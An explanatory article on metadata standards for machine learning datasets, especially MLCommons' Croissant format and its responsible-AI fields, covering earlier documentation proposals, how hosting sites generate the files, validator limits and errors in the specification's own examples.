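# Metadata standards for machine learning datasets: responsible-AI extensions, slow adoption and the cost of retrofitting older datasets

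## Dataset metadata and why machine learning lacked a standard for it

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, recorded speech or rows of a table, that developers use to train or test models. Metadata is information about the dataset, such as its name, licence and file format, who made it and why. A metadata schema is a fixed list of fields for that information, with rules for their values, and the named properties in the list make up its vocabulary. Government data portals and search engines had schemas for datasets well before 2024, while machine learning relied mostly on free text. In 2024 the engineering consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format, along with extra fields for responsible-AI matters such as how the data was collected, who labelled it and what its biases are. Hundreds of thousands of datasets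 now have a Croissant file, but most of those extra fields are empty.

### What the files show and what they leave out

Suppose a state agency publishes a year of daily weather readings from stations across New York as a CSV file. A program can extract the file's structural metadata by counting the rows and columns, recognising that one column holds dates and another holds numbers, measuring the file's size and computing a checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. It can't work out from the file why the temperatures have a gap in February, whether somebody moved a station from a field to a rooftop in June, or whether a company may train a commercial model on the readings. Those answers are contextual metadata, which covers why, how, by whom and under what terms people made the data. They are kept in somebody's memory, an old email or a contract, and are easily lost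 when that person changes jobs.

The distinction holds up well in practice, though it isn't perfectly sharp. Software can guess, for example, that a July maximum of 95 is in Fahrenheit. People who design documentation keep arriving at the same distinction. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, separate the observable aspects of a dataset from the "unobservable" ones, meaning the human decisions, assumptions and policies behind it. The two kinds of information also take different amounts of effort to document. When Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, rated the parts of their own documentation scheme, they rated summary statistics and plots as low in manual effort, and provenance (where the data came from) and descriptions of the variables as high.

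The division of labour looks much the same eight years later. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a program that generates Croissant metadata for a dataset but includes responsible-AI fields only when a user supplies them.

### Web standards for describing data

The Data Catalog Vocabulary, or DCAT, grew out of government sites such as data.gov and data.gov.uk. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, first standardised it in 2014, and W3C's *Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT)* (2024) is the third version. DCAT lets separate catalogues describe their holdings in the same terms, so one query can search several of them. It also distinguishes a dataset, which is conceptual, from its distributions, the forms in which people obtain it. A set of weather readings is one dataset whether people get it as a CSV file or through a web service. European Union institutions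 build open-data portals on DCAT, as Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) note in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*.

Schema.org is a broader vocabulary that website owners use to mark up pages about events, people, volcanoes and much else so that search engines can index them. Its editors originally based the part for datasets on DCAT, according to *Data and Datasets overview*, a background note on the schema.org site. The reference page for that part, *Dataset*, lists six properties specific to datasets, including the variables measured and the measurement technique. Dozens more come from a parent category, CreativeWork, which also covers films and books. Some of these, such as the property for fictional characters, are less useful for datasets than others, such as creator, licence, publication date, and coverage in space and time.

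Under the FAIR principles, which date from 2016, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These are goals rather than a schema, so each community chooses its own metadata fields, and a publisher can pursue the goals with DCAT, schema.org or something else.

Metadata in any of these vocabularies still needs a file format. The usual one for schema.org, and the one that Croissant's designers chose, is JSON-LD. JSON is a common text format that pairs names with values, and JSON-LD adds a way to fix what the names mean. A minimal description of the weather data takes three lines:

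```json
{ "@context": "https://schema.org/", "@type": "Dataset",
  "name": "Daily weather readings, New York, 2023",
  "temporalCoverage": "2023", "spatialCoverage": "New York State" }
```

*JSON-LD 1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2020) defines a context as a set of rules for interpreting the document. Here, the "@context" entry links each short name to schema.org's definition of it, so any program that supports schema.org can interpret "temporalCoverage" as the period the data describes, not the date of publication. A publisher who needs terms from a second vocabulary gives that vocabulary a prefix in the context and writes the prefix before each term. Croissant's responsible-AI properties, for example, all use the prefix "rai:".

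In the specification, a property with a null value means the same as a missing property. An empty field therefore doesn't show why it is empty. The creator may not have known the answer, may have thought the question irrelevant, or may never have seen it. Readers can tell which only if the creator wrote down the reason.

The web had workable standards, but machine learning did not simply adopt one, partly because of how its datasets are structured. A typical image dataset is an archive of thousands of pictures plus a table of labels. To load it, a program has to know which row belongs to which picture, which column holds the label, and which examples the creators set aside for testing. DCAT's designers deliberately made no assumptions about file formats, which suits a catalogue but does not help a program load the data. Two other frameworks, Data Packages and CSV on the Web, describe the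 contents of files in more detail, but they deal with tables. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) reviewed these options and judged schema.org's properties insufficient for datasets with complex layouts. They were arguing for their own format, but schema.org's vocabulary supports their judgment, since none of its six dataset-specific properties concerns labels or the split between training and test data.

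Habit was the other reason machine learning lacked a metadata standard. W3C published recommendations in 2015 for attaching metadata to CSV files, the simplest case, but Holland and colleagues observed three years later that data scientists had not widely adopted them.

### Documentation in prose, 2018 to 2022

Researchers who worried about biased models cared less about loading files than about contextual metadata. Between 2018 and 2022, they proposed several kinds of document for recording it.

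The best-known format for documenting datasets is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated as a draft in March 2018, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions fall into seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Some are easy to answer, such as how many instances the dataset contains. Others require detailed answers about how much crowdworkers earned, whether the people in the data consented and could later withdraw consent, and which tasks the dataset should not be used for. The wording discourages yes/no answers. Gebru and colleagues recommended that creators read all the questions before collecting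 any data, because they hoped the questions would change what creators did.

"Datasheets for Datasets" warns that datasheets "will necessarily impose overhead on dataset creators" and might also expose an organisation to legal risk, for instance by revealing proprietary information. Its authors expected creators to write datasheets only where the task fitted into existing workflows. An early version used in trials had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams were likely to avoid answering it, so the authors spread such questions across the other groups. The paper includes two sample datasheets for existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. These show that an outsider can fill in a datasheet after the fact, but the authors picked both datasets largely because the original creators had documented them unusually well.

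Data statements cover language data only. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, started from the observation that a system trained on one population's speech tends to do worse on another's. They wanted a record of:

- why the curators chose these texts
- the language variety, down to the regional form
- the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status
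- the same for the annotators (the people who labelled the texts), plus their training
- the situation in which people spoke or wrote
- genre and topic
- recording quality
- anything else of relevance, and the data statements of any source datasets

A full statement would accompany the dataset, and every paper that used the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman's worked example is a set of about 19,000 tweets with hate-speech labels. For the expert annotators, the statement gives an age range and counts by gender, ethnicity, native language and income level. For the 1,065 crowdworkers, it gives only country of residence and says that no other information was available. Bender and Friedman argue that saying this is more informative than leaving the item out, since a null value doesn't show that the information was unavailable.

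The Dataset Nutrition Label was modelled on the panel on food packaging. Holland and colleagues built a prototype with seven modules, using a table of payments to doctors compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. A person had to write the descriptions in three modules: basic metadata (the only compulsory module), provenance and the meaning of each variable. The other four held statistics and plots, which software could largely produce. The label was the most automated of the early proposals, but its makers then moved away from automation. Data practitioners told them that a single static label could not serve every use of a dataset, and that many data scientists wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a suitable tool. In response, *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a label on which the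 reader picks an intended use and sees warnings relevant to it. Those warnings draw on written answers to questions, many taken directly from the datasheet proposal. The new label omitted the quantitative modules, which its makers planned to bring back later.

Pushkarna and colleagues developed Data Cards at Google, working with 12 teams over two years and producing 22 cards. Their template covers 31 themes, from funding and retention policy to labelling instructions and known skews, with questions at three levels of depth for each. The first level covers whether something is present, such as sensitive human attributes. The second covers details, such as whether the team collected those attributes on purpose, and software can often supply such details more accurately than people can. The third covers reasons. Creators found these questions the hardest because they had to put implicit knowledge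 into words, but it was these answers that let readers assess risk.

The Google study is also the best early evidence of how busy people fill in such forms. Dataset creators tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which carried over answers that were wrong for the new data. They also deleted sections, and they wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. The study took place inside one company, where the form's designers could help, so these problems are probably worse elsewhere.

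### Why software could not use the answers

All four proposals produced mostly prose, sometimes arranged in boxes. A researcher might want every speech dataset whose annotators were native speakers. One creator might write "we recruited annotators locally in Nairobi", another "all labellers grew up speaking the language", and a third might leave the matter out. A person can quickly interpret these descriptions, but a search engine in 2020 had no field to filter on. The headings varied too. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, found that scientists in different fields call the same step "gathering", "collection" or "acquisition". Their extraction software, which uses a language model to read the documents, needed a dictionary of such synonyms because the inconsistent wording made its answers worse.

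Jain and colleagues, who wrote the responsible-AI extension to Croissant, list the defects of the prose formats as overlapping content, no standard structure, and no connection to the tools that practitioners use. These criticisms are accurate, but the use of prose was largely deliberate, and the people best placed to write a common schema had reasons not to want one yet. Gebru and colleagues said that datasheets were not meant to be automated, because automation would defeat their purpose of making creators reflect, and that datasheets should not replace schemas. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements in wide use before anyone standardised them. They described a hypothetical future in which a professional association makes standardised statements compulsory. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls abruptly, because submissions with missing or insufficient data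 statements are rejected, and some researchers stop making new datasets because they can copy the statements of old ones.

Hosting sites might have imposed a standard, but before 2024 each had its own approach to documentation. Four sites matter most for machine learning: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML, and the much older repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Hugging Face encouraged uploaders to write a dataset card, a documentation page modelled on the datasheet, with a summary, the data fields and splits, and sections on social impact and bias. Kaggle let users upload metadata on composition and context. OpenML had its own documentation scheme. Many older UCI datasets came with a plain text file that described the attributes and named the donors. When a dataset moved from one site to another, its description did not transfer in a form the new site could process.

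Croissant supplied the shared fields in 2024, but two problems remain. Creators of new datasets now have a standard place to record how they collected and labelled their data, but they mostly leave it blank. Datasets released before the fields existed, many of which are still heavily used, need someone to add the metadata afterwards. This is known as retrofitting, and the contextual information it requires may no longer be available. Bender and Friedman warned in 2018 that for widely used older datasets, "documentation may be lacking, memories imperfect, and dataset curators no longer accessible".

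## How the Croissant format describes a dataset

A Croissant file is a JSON-LD document that describes a dataset using schema.org's vocabulary plus some terms of its own. Akhtar and colleagues divide its contents into four layers: general metadata, the files that make up the dataset, the structure of the records inside those files, and what parts of a record mean for machine learning. They illustrate the layers with PASS, a large collection of photographs that contain no people. PASS consists of archives of JPEG images and a CSV table with details such as the date and location of each photo. A person who opens the table can guess that its column of long codes matches the names of the image files, but a program needs instructions to connect the two, and most of a Croissant file consists of instructions of this kind.

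### General metadata

The PASS description opens with basic facts:

```json
"@type": "sc:Dataset",
"name": "PASS",
"license": "cc-by-4.0",
"description": "Large-scale image dataset without any humans"
```

The prefix "sc" stands for schema.org, and "cr", which appears further down, for Croissant's own vocabulary. Schema.org leaves publishers free to fill in whichever properties they like, but MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sorts them by importance:

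| Status | Properties |
|---|---|
| Required | @context, @type, conformsTo, name, description, license, url, creator, datePublished, distribution |
| Recommended | keywords, publisher, version, dateCreated, dateModified, sameAs, sdLicence, inLanguage |
| Optional | citeAs, isLiveDataset, sdVersion, and any other schema.org property that applies to datasets |

Most of the property names are self-explanatory. The conformsTo property gives the version of Croissant that the file follows, and the two properties that begin with "sd" describe the metadata itself, which can have its own licence and version number. The RAI fields belong to a separate extension, so a publisher can meet every requirement in the table without filling in any RAI fields.

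### Files

Schema.org already has a distribution property, but there it means one complete downloadable form of the dataset. Publishers often use it to list separate parts, which is technically a mistake and still doesn't explain how the parts relate. Croissant narrows the property to two kinds of value. A FileObject is a single file, and a FileSet is a group of similar files, such as a folder of images, that a program should treat as individual items. For PASS, the list looks like this when shortened to one archive:

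```json
"distribution": [
  { "@id": "metadata", "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv", "contentUrl": ".../pass_metadata.csv" },
  { "@id": "pass9", "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "encodingFormat": "application/x-tar", "contentUrl": ".../PASS.9.tar" },
  { "@id": "image-files", "@type": "cr:FileSet",
    "includes": "*.jpg", "containedIn": { "@id": "pass9" } } ]
```

The last entry selects every file in the archive whose name ends in ".jpg". Each "@id" names a part of the dataset so that other parts of the description can refer to it.

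A FileObject can also include a checksum, which lets a program confirm that it downloaded the same bytes the publisher described. This works badly for data that keeps changing, so Croissant has a separate flag, isLiveDataset. Suppose the New York weather agency keeps one file per year and adds new readings every day. Following the specification's advice, it would provide checksums for the finished years and omit the current year's until the year ends. Adding today's readings wouldn't change the dataset's version number, but correcting an error in an old year would.

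### Records, and how images join a table

A list of files doesn't tell a program what one training example looks like. For that, Croissant has the RecordSet, a collection of records with the same structure, and the Field, one piece of information within each record. This condensed RecordSet joins the PASS photographs to the table:

```json
{ "@id": "images", "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "field": [
    { "@id": "images/image_content",
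      "source": { "extract": { "fileProperty": "content" },
                  "fileSet": { "@id": "image-files" } } },
    { "@id": "images/hash",
      "source": { "extract": { "fileProperty": "filename" },
                  "transform": { "regex": "([^\\/]*)\\.jpg" },
                  "fileSet": { "@id": "image-files" } },
      "references": { "column": "hash",
                      "fileObject": { "@id": "metadata" } } },
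    { "@id": "images/date_taken",
      "source": { "extract": { "column": "datetaken" },
                  "fileObject": { "@id": "metadata" } } } ] }
```

For an image called 3f2a.jpg, the program creates a record and puts the picture in image_content. To fill the hash field, it applies the regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to the file name and keeps the part before ".jpg", which is "3f2a". The "references" entry links these codes to the hash column of the CSV table, so the program finds the row with the code "3f2a" and copies its date into date_taken. Repeating this for every image produces a series of records, each with a photo, a code and a date. Whoever uses the data doesn't need to know that the photo and the date came from different files.

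Croissant describes different kinds of data with the same few parts. A plain text file becomes a record with a single field, a table row becomes a record with one field per column, and fields can be nested when the data is hierarchical.

### Splits, labels and other machine learning terms

The top layer attaches meanings to fields. In the 2024 paper's version of PASS, for instance, latitude and longitude together have schema.org's type for geographic coordinates, so software can interpret them as a point on a map. PASS has no labels, so a better example for the rest is COCO, a widely used set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects.

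COCO divides its images into training, validation and test sets. Its Croissant file lists the three sets in a small RecordSet of type cr:Split and uses a regular expression to identify each image's set from its path. When a user asks only for the validation images, a tool can download that archive and skip the 13.5 GB training archive. Another type, cr:Label, marks the field that holds the answers a model should learn to predict. COCO's labels include bounding boxes, which are rectangles around objects, each stored as four numbers. The Field can also name the box format, because the first two numbers could give either the centre of the rectangle or one of its corners. MLCommons still describes this layer as experimental.

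### Loading and search

With the description in place, a few lines of Python are enough to go through the photographs:

```python
import mlcroissant as mlc
photos = mlc.Dataset("pass.json")
for photo in photos.records(record_set="images"):
    print(photo)
```

Without the Croissant file, each user would have to write code to download and unpack the archives and match the images to the table. The three main frameworks for building models, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, can all use the same file. The TensorFlow Datasets library reads it and saves the data to disk in a form that works with all three. Akhtar and colleagues note that PyTorch users can also wrap the record loop directly.

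Croissant also makes a publisher's datasets easier to find. It extends schema.org, so search engines that index schema.org metadata can index a Croissant file if the publisher embeds it in the dataset's web page. Google Dataset Search lets users limit results to datasets with Croissant metadata, wherever they are hosted.

Easier loading and search are good reasons to publish a Croissant file, but they aren't reasons to fill in the contextual part, which includes details such as how much the annotators earned. A loader needs only file locations and column names, and a search engine can work fairly well with a title, a description and some keywords.

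### How hosting sites generate the file

Most publishers don't write the Croissant file by hand, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate it after someone uploads a dataset. These sites combine what their software finds in the data with what the uploader typed into their forms.

Hugging Face first converts the upload to Parquet, a file format that stores tables column by column. According to the 2024 version of its *Dataset viewer documentation*, the site automatically converted only public datasets under 5 GB, but it published data that was already in Parquet without changing it. The column names and types in the Parquet files supply the structure. The site then adds the name, description, licence, keywords and account name from the dataset's page.

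Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata* shows the Croissant file generated for DuoRC, a set of questions about film plots that IBM published. The file is good enough to load the questions, but its description of each column only repeats the column's name, as in "Column 'plot' from the Hugging Face parquet file." The software skipped the column of answers. The file has no publication date, and it has a link to a bug report where the checksum should be. The context at the top defines short names for data biases, data collection and sensitive personal information, but the rest of the file never uses them. The keywords include "crowdsourced", which a program can filter on, but they don't show which part of the work the crowd did. The only explanation that crowdworkers supplied the questions and answers is in the general description, which is prose copied from the dataset card.

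Some older datasets on Hugging Face use a Python script to load their data instead of providing files in a standard layout. According to a reply in the forum thread *Generating Croissant Metadata for Custom Image Dataset*, the site can't generate a Croissant file for these datasets, and the owner would have to convert the data to Parquet or rearrange it into a supported folder structure.

*Croissant Baker* tested Hugging Face and Kaggle by uploading seven medical and satellite datasets to both. Hugging Face's Croissant files had no RecordSets for five of the datasets, and Kaggle's had none for three. The paper promotes a rival tool and chose the kinds of data that tool handles well, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary tables and images. In a set of intensive-care records, Kaggle's software labelled four columns as dates, although they held minutes since the patient's admission.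 The software had guessed what the columns meant from their appearance, which is the usual risk when a program fills in more than a dataset's structure.

Hospitals often can't upload patient data to a public site, so they need a tool that runs on their own computers, such as Croissant Baker. Many public data portals run on CKAN, open-source software that supports Croissant. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that co-wrote version 1.1 of the format, helped add that support. CKAN maps the existing entries in a portal's catalogue to Croissant and adds column names and types for tables in the portal's own database.

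### What the validator checks

MLCommons' *mlcroissant*, the library in the Python example above, is also the standard validator. Its static check uses only the description and catches missing mandatory fields and logical faults, such as a Field whose source is a file that the description doesn't list. Its dynamic check follows the description's instructions to download the files, unpack them and try to produce records. Only errors, not warnings, make validation fail. In tests by the Croissant Baker team, the library detected a removed file, a renamed part of a heart recording and a changed column name. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, runs an online checker built on the library that also checks for the RAI fields the conference requires.

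None of these checks can establish that a statement is true. Juan Pablo Tosca Villanueva, a developer, showed this unintentionally in *Croissant Editor*, a discussion thread that Durbin (2024) started. Villanueva ran the validator on Hugging Face's file for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s. It reported five errors, all caused by two wrong prefixes, and three warnings about a missing citation, version number and publication date. Villanueva corrected the prefixes, entered "TEST" as the citation and that day's date, 19 March 2024, as the publication date, and the file passed with no errors or warnings. A file from Kaggle failed because it had an MD5 checksum, an older type, where the validator expected SHA-256. Relabelling the checksum as SHA-256 made the file pass.

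Both hosting sites had only just introduced Croissant and may well have fixed those faults since. A validator that loads the data can check a statement about a file against the file itself, but it still cannot check whether annotators gave informed consent or whether a dataset has no known biases, because it has nothing to compare those statements with.

The thread also shows that required fields were not always enforced, since the specification requires a publication date but the validator at the time only recommended one. Even the specification's own PASS example has no creator or publication date. It also lacks a comma, which makes it invalid JSON, and its "SHA-256" checksums have 32 digits, the length of an MD5 checksum, instead of 64. These errors do no harm, because the example is meant to teach the format rather than to be loaded, but they suggest that these files are hard to write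 by hand. Akhtar and colleagues expected this difficulty and built a visual editor, which lets people fill in a form and infers the structure from data they upload.

### What version 1.1 added

MLCommons published version 1.1 of Croissant on 29 January 2026. Version 1.0 had mostly helped programs load data, and the new version adds ways to record where data came from and what people may do with it. It uses existing vocabularies for both.

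For provenance, Croissant recommends PROV-O, a W3C vocabulary that describes history in terms of things, the activities that produced them, and the people, organisations or software responsible. PASS, for example, consists of photographs from an older collection called YFCC-100M. The specification's example mentions this in the free-text description of the hash column, where a program is unlikely to find it. A PASS file could now state it properly:

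```json
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "urn:dataset:YFCC-100M" },
"prov:wasGeneratedBy": { "@type": "prov:Activity",
                         "prov:label": "Removal of photos showing people" }
```

If somebody later withdrew YFCC-100M, a search for this property would find every dataset that declared it as a source. Publishers can also attach these properties to a single file, column or value, for instance to mark a column of labels as the output of a particular program. In the specification's most detailed example, each label in a table points to the person who assigned it, with that person's age and gender taken from other columns in the same row. A researcher could then check whether older and younger annotators labelled the same kind of image differently. This only works if the dataset's creators kept a record of who assigned each label, because adopting the format later can't restore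 lost records.

A publisher can also link the data itself to outside vocabularies, for example by declaring that a column contains cities as Wikidata, a public database of facts, defines them. Software can then match that column to city columns in other datasets, whatever their headings. MLCommons leaves it to each program to interpret the outside terms, so a program that doesn't support Wikidata can't use the link.

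Usage terms go into a schema.org property called usageInfo. For simple conditions, Croissant recommends the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a set of standard codes that biomedical researchers already use for consent and data-use terms. For combinations of conditions, it recommends the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties. Suppose a hospital releases a set of scans for any kind of research, as long as it is non-commercial. Following the specification's pattern, the hospital could write:

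```json
"usageInfo": {
  "@type": ["odrl:Offer", "CreativeWork"],
  "odrl:permission": {
    "odrl:constraint": { "odrl:rightOperand": { "@id": "duo:0000018" },
                         "odrl:operator": { "@id": "odrl:eq" } },
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "duo:0000042" } } }
```

The code ending in 42 is the permitted action, general research use. The code ending in 18 is the constraint, which limits that permission to non-commercial use. A program searching for training data on behalf of a company could read the fragment and skip the scans without a lawyer having to interpret a licence. The fragment doesn't prevent access, however, so a program that ignores it can still download the scans.

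Even a program that follows the standard would have to guess how to apply some terms. The constraint requires something to equal "non-commercial use only" but doesn't specify what. One program might compare the phrase with the purpose of the request, while another might skip the condition because it can't interpret it. Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, points out that neither would be breaking the standard, because version 1.1 doesn't specify how to evaluate a condition, what to do when a program can't evaluate it, or what record to keep of the decision. One of the specification's own examples is also inconsistent. The text introduces it as permitting general research use, but the code contains the DUO term for health, medical or biomedical use. A program that applied the code would refuse a historian's request even though the text permits it.

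Chernov proposes a stricter add-on with only five operators, such as "at least" and "is one of", and a rule that a program must refuse any request whose conditions it can't check. Chernov wrote the same policies in three notations, one of them ODRL, and tested each version with 184 requests. The decisions all matched, but a single program made them. The result therefore shows that ODRL can express precise rules once somebody has defined what they mean, but not that independently written programs would reach the same decisions.

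Chernov also found a fault in conformsTo, the property that lists the specifications a file follows. Croissant's standard context makes JSON-LD software read the value as English text instead of a link, so the software can't follow it to the specification. When Chernov rewrote the value as a proper link, mlcroissant rejected the file. As of September 2026, Chernov had reported the fault to MLCommons and left the text values in place.

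### Describing a dataset without changing it

Croissant describes a dataset in a separate file that refers to the images, tables and archives by address, without changing their contents, formats or locations. This is a large part of why the hosting sites could adopt it so quickly. Akhtar and colleagues report that the sites only had to add fields to metadata they already published.

It also makes retrofitting possible in principle. Nobody has to repackage an old dataset or move it to another site, and existing code for it continues to work. Someone other than the dataset's creator can write the description, without the creator's help, as long as the files are still online. MLCommons' collection of examples includes a Croissant file for the 2014 edition of COCO, which came out ten years before the format did.

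An outsider can work out all of the resource layer and usually most of the structure from the files, though column types can mislead, as in the intensive-care data. The general metadata is harder to work out, even the required fields. A folder of JPEGs doesn't normally contain its licence, its creator's name or its release date. Somebody can look these up in a paper or on a website for a famous dataset like COCO, but if the dataset is obscure and its website has disappeared, they may be as hard to recover as the reasons for collecting the data.

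## The responsible-AI vocabulary added to Croissant

The RAI fields are the 20 properties of an extension called Croissant-RAI, which MLCommons released on 6 March 2024, the same day as Croissant itself. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) doesn't mark any of them as required. Nineteen take ordinary text and one takes a date. Text fields are quick to fill in and suit any kind of dataset, but software can't easily check whether an answer is relevant or even describes the right dataset.

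### How the designers chose the fields

The designers came from universities, companies and public bodies, including King's College London, Google and NASA. As Jain and colleagues describe the process, the group first agreed on a set of use cases and then compared eight existing ways of documenting datasets. Hugging Face's dataset cards, Kaggle's metadata, the Dataset Nutrition Label and Data Cards have already come up. The others were:

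- CrowdWorkSheets, a framework for recording decisions about crowdsourced annotation
- the Fairness Datasets Ontology, which connects the fields of short dataset summaries to outside vocabularies
- DescribeML, a small formal language for describing datasets
- Croissant itself, so that the extension would not duplicate its core fields

Next, the group wrote competency questions, which a reader should be able to answer from a finished dataset description. One might be "How many people labelled each image?" If no existing field can hold the answer, the vocabulary needs a new one. The group then defined the properties and tested them by describing sample datasets and asking users what was confusing.

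The vocabulary draws heavily on earlier prose formats. Its fields for biases, limitations and social impact follow Hugging Face's documentation, and its main field for data collection follows Kaggle's. Its main addition is a fixed name for each heading, so that a program can at least find the paragraph about bias.

Jain and colleagues give five use cases:

- **Data life cycle:** who made the dataset and why, what sources they used, and how they processed and maintain it.
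- **Data labelling:** which platform the annotators used, how many people labelled each item, who they were, and what software helped.
- **Participatory data:** how a large, loosely coordinated group made a dataset. Examples include citizen science projects and Wikidata, which has about 23,000 editors.
- **AI safety and fairness evaluation:** known biases, risks and restrictions on use.
- **Regulatory compliance:** what lawyers and compliance officers need to know, for instance about personal data.

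The specification also lists traceability and inclusion, which MLCommons left for later releases. Traceability here means identifying which features of the data most influenced a model's predictions, and inclusion concerns how well a dataset represents groups such as people with disabilities. A second version of the vocabulary does not seem to have been released yet. In December 2025, JoanGi (2025), a contributor to the Croissant project, drafted text for the core specification that linked to version 1.1 of the RAI vocabulary, and a reviewer pointed out that this version didn't exist yet. *RAI Metadata*, a guide to the metadata generator Croissant Baker, still uses version 1.0.

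### The 20 properties

The specification assigns each property to one use case. All the names below take the prefix "rai:".

| Use case | Property | What it records | Type | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data life cycle | dataCollection | How people collected the data | Text | One |
| | dataCollectionType | Kind of collection, such as surveys or web scraping | Text | Many |
| | dataCollectionMissingData | What data is missing | Text | One |
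| | dataCollectionRawData | Source of the data | Text | One |
| | dataCollectionTimeframe | Start and end of collection | Date and time | Many |
| | dataPreprocessingProtocol | Steps needed before a model could use the data | Text | Many |
| Data labelling | dataAnnotationProtocol | The labelling task and the workforce | Text | One |
| | dataAnnotationPlatform | Platform or tool for human annotators | Text | Many |
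| | dataAnnotationAnalysis | How raw annotations became final labels, including disagreements | Text | Many |
| | annotationsPerItem | Number of human labels per item | Text | One |
| | annotatorDemographics | Who the annotators were | Text | Many |
| | machineAnnotationTools | Software that annotated the data | Text | Many |
| AI safety and fairness | dataSocialImpact | Possible effects on society | Text | One |
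| | dataBiases | Biases in the dataset | Text | Many |
| | dataLimitations | Known limits and uses to avoid | Text | Many |
| | dataUseCases | Intended and recommended uses | Text | Many |
| Regulatory compliance | dataImputationProtocol | How the creators filled in missing values | Text | One |
| | dataManipulationProtocol | Other changes to the data | Text | One |
| | dataReleaseMaintenancePlan | Update schedule, maintainers and plans for withdrawal | Text | Many |
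| | personalSensitiveInformation | Sensitive human attributes, such as age or gender | Text | Many |

Participatory data isn't in the table because it has no properties of its own. The slides *Croissant-RAI* (Jain, 2024) list several for it, including the demographics of the collection team and the platform they used, but version 1.0 doesn't define these. A project in which volunteers record bird sightings would have to describe the volunteers in the general field for data collection.

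The table also has no field for what annotators earned or whether people consented to the use of their data, although the datasheet includes questions about both. A creator can still describe them in any of the text fields, which accept anything, but different creators may choose different fields.

The property closest to a controlled list is dataCollectionType, for which the specification recommends 15 values plus "Others". A file that uses a different phrase in this field is still valid.

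### A well-documented dataset: DICES-350

One of the specification's worked examples is DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. Raters judged whether each contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation or other problems. The dataset is meant to show how such judgments differ between groups of people, so its users need to know a lot about the raters.

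The RAI fields provide much of this. The creators recruited 123 raters and dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men. Of these, 49 were from Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Twenty-five were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Few datasets describe their annotators this well, and a researcher can read the description in a minute.

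A program gets less out of it. Here are two of the fields, shortened:

```json
"rai:annotationsPerItem":
  "350 conversations ... 16 safety criteria, i.e., 104 unique ratings ...",
"rai:annotatorDemographics":
  "... 57 women and 47 men; 27 gen X+, ..."
```

DICES-350 has 104 human labels per item, but the field also contains the numbers 350 and 16, so a program searching for datasets with at least ten labels per item has to identify the right number. A numeric field would have avoided this problem.

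The demographic field has a different weakness. It gives a separate total for each characteristic, so readers cannot work out how many of the Generation Z raters were women. The field also includes the useful information that all raters signed a consent form for the collection of their demographic details, but nothing would direct a program searching for consent information to this field.

### A filled field with the wrong answer: ROOTS

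Another example describes ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual text collection that the BigScience research project assembled to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. About 62% of the text came from language resources that the project's members selected and documented, and the rest came from a web crawl.

However, the rai:dataBiases field for ROOTS lists "multiple sub-ratings which specify the type of safety concern" for each conversation. The longer version in the specification also discusses the limited number of age, gender and ethnic groups among the raters. Nothing else in the description of ROOTS mentions raters or safety ratings. The same paragraph appears word for word in the DICES-350 example, where it fits the dataset.

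Somebody probably used the DICES description as a template and forgot to replace one entry. Google's dataset creators made the same kind of mistake when they copied finished Data Cards. The DICES error was in the specification in March 2024 and was still there in the paper by Jain and colleagues, who present the excerpt as showing biases in the sources of ROOTS. The paper's 18 authors missed it, even though one of them, Lora Aroyo, is also the first author of the DICES paper, so a busy dataset creator could miss such an error too.

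The same file does contain information about bias in ROOTS, under rai:dataLimitations. The entries there include the over-representation of pornographic spam in the crawled text and of "privileged voices and language varieties" in the collection as a whole. Most people would call these biases. In the example for The Stack, a collection of computer code, the over-representation of popular programming languages is listed under biases. The biases field for DICES-350 also includes a sentence that begins "A limitation of the dataset". Anyone comparing bias across the three datasets would need to read both fields. The distinction seems hard to apply in general, and in a trial of the format, annotators agreed less about the RAI fields than about the core ones.

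The specification's four examples contain several other slips. The DICES-350 entry for dataCollectionType gives the number of conversations and raters instead of a kind of collection. The same field for HLS Burn Scars, a set of satellite images of burnt land, gives the number and size of the images. The ROOTS example lists kinds of collection, but uses "Manual Human Curation" instead of the recommended "Manual Human Curator", so a search for the recommended value would miss it. The ROOTS entry for social impact states that its source lists no specific impacts, but still praises the project's "proactive stance" on them.

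Four examples written for teaching can't show how often such errors occur in real files, but they do show that a check for empty fields can miss them. For RAI metadata, the NeurIPS validator checks only that the required fields are present. Those include five of the 20 properties. The ROOTS example fills all five, but one of them describes the wrong dataset.

### One property under several names

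A fixed name for each heading helps only if everyone uses it. JSON-LD software treats rai:dataLimitations and rai:dataLimitation as unrelated properties, so a search for one won't find the other.

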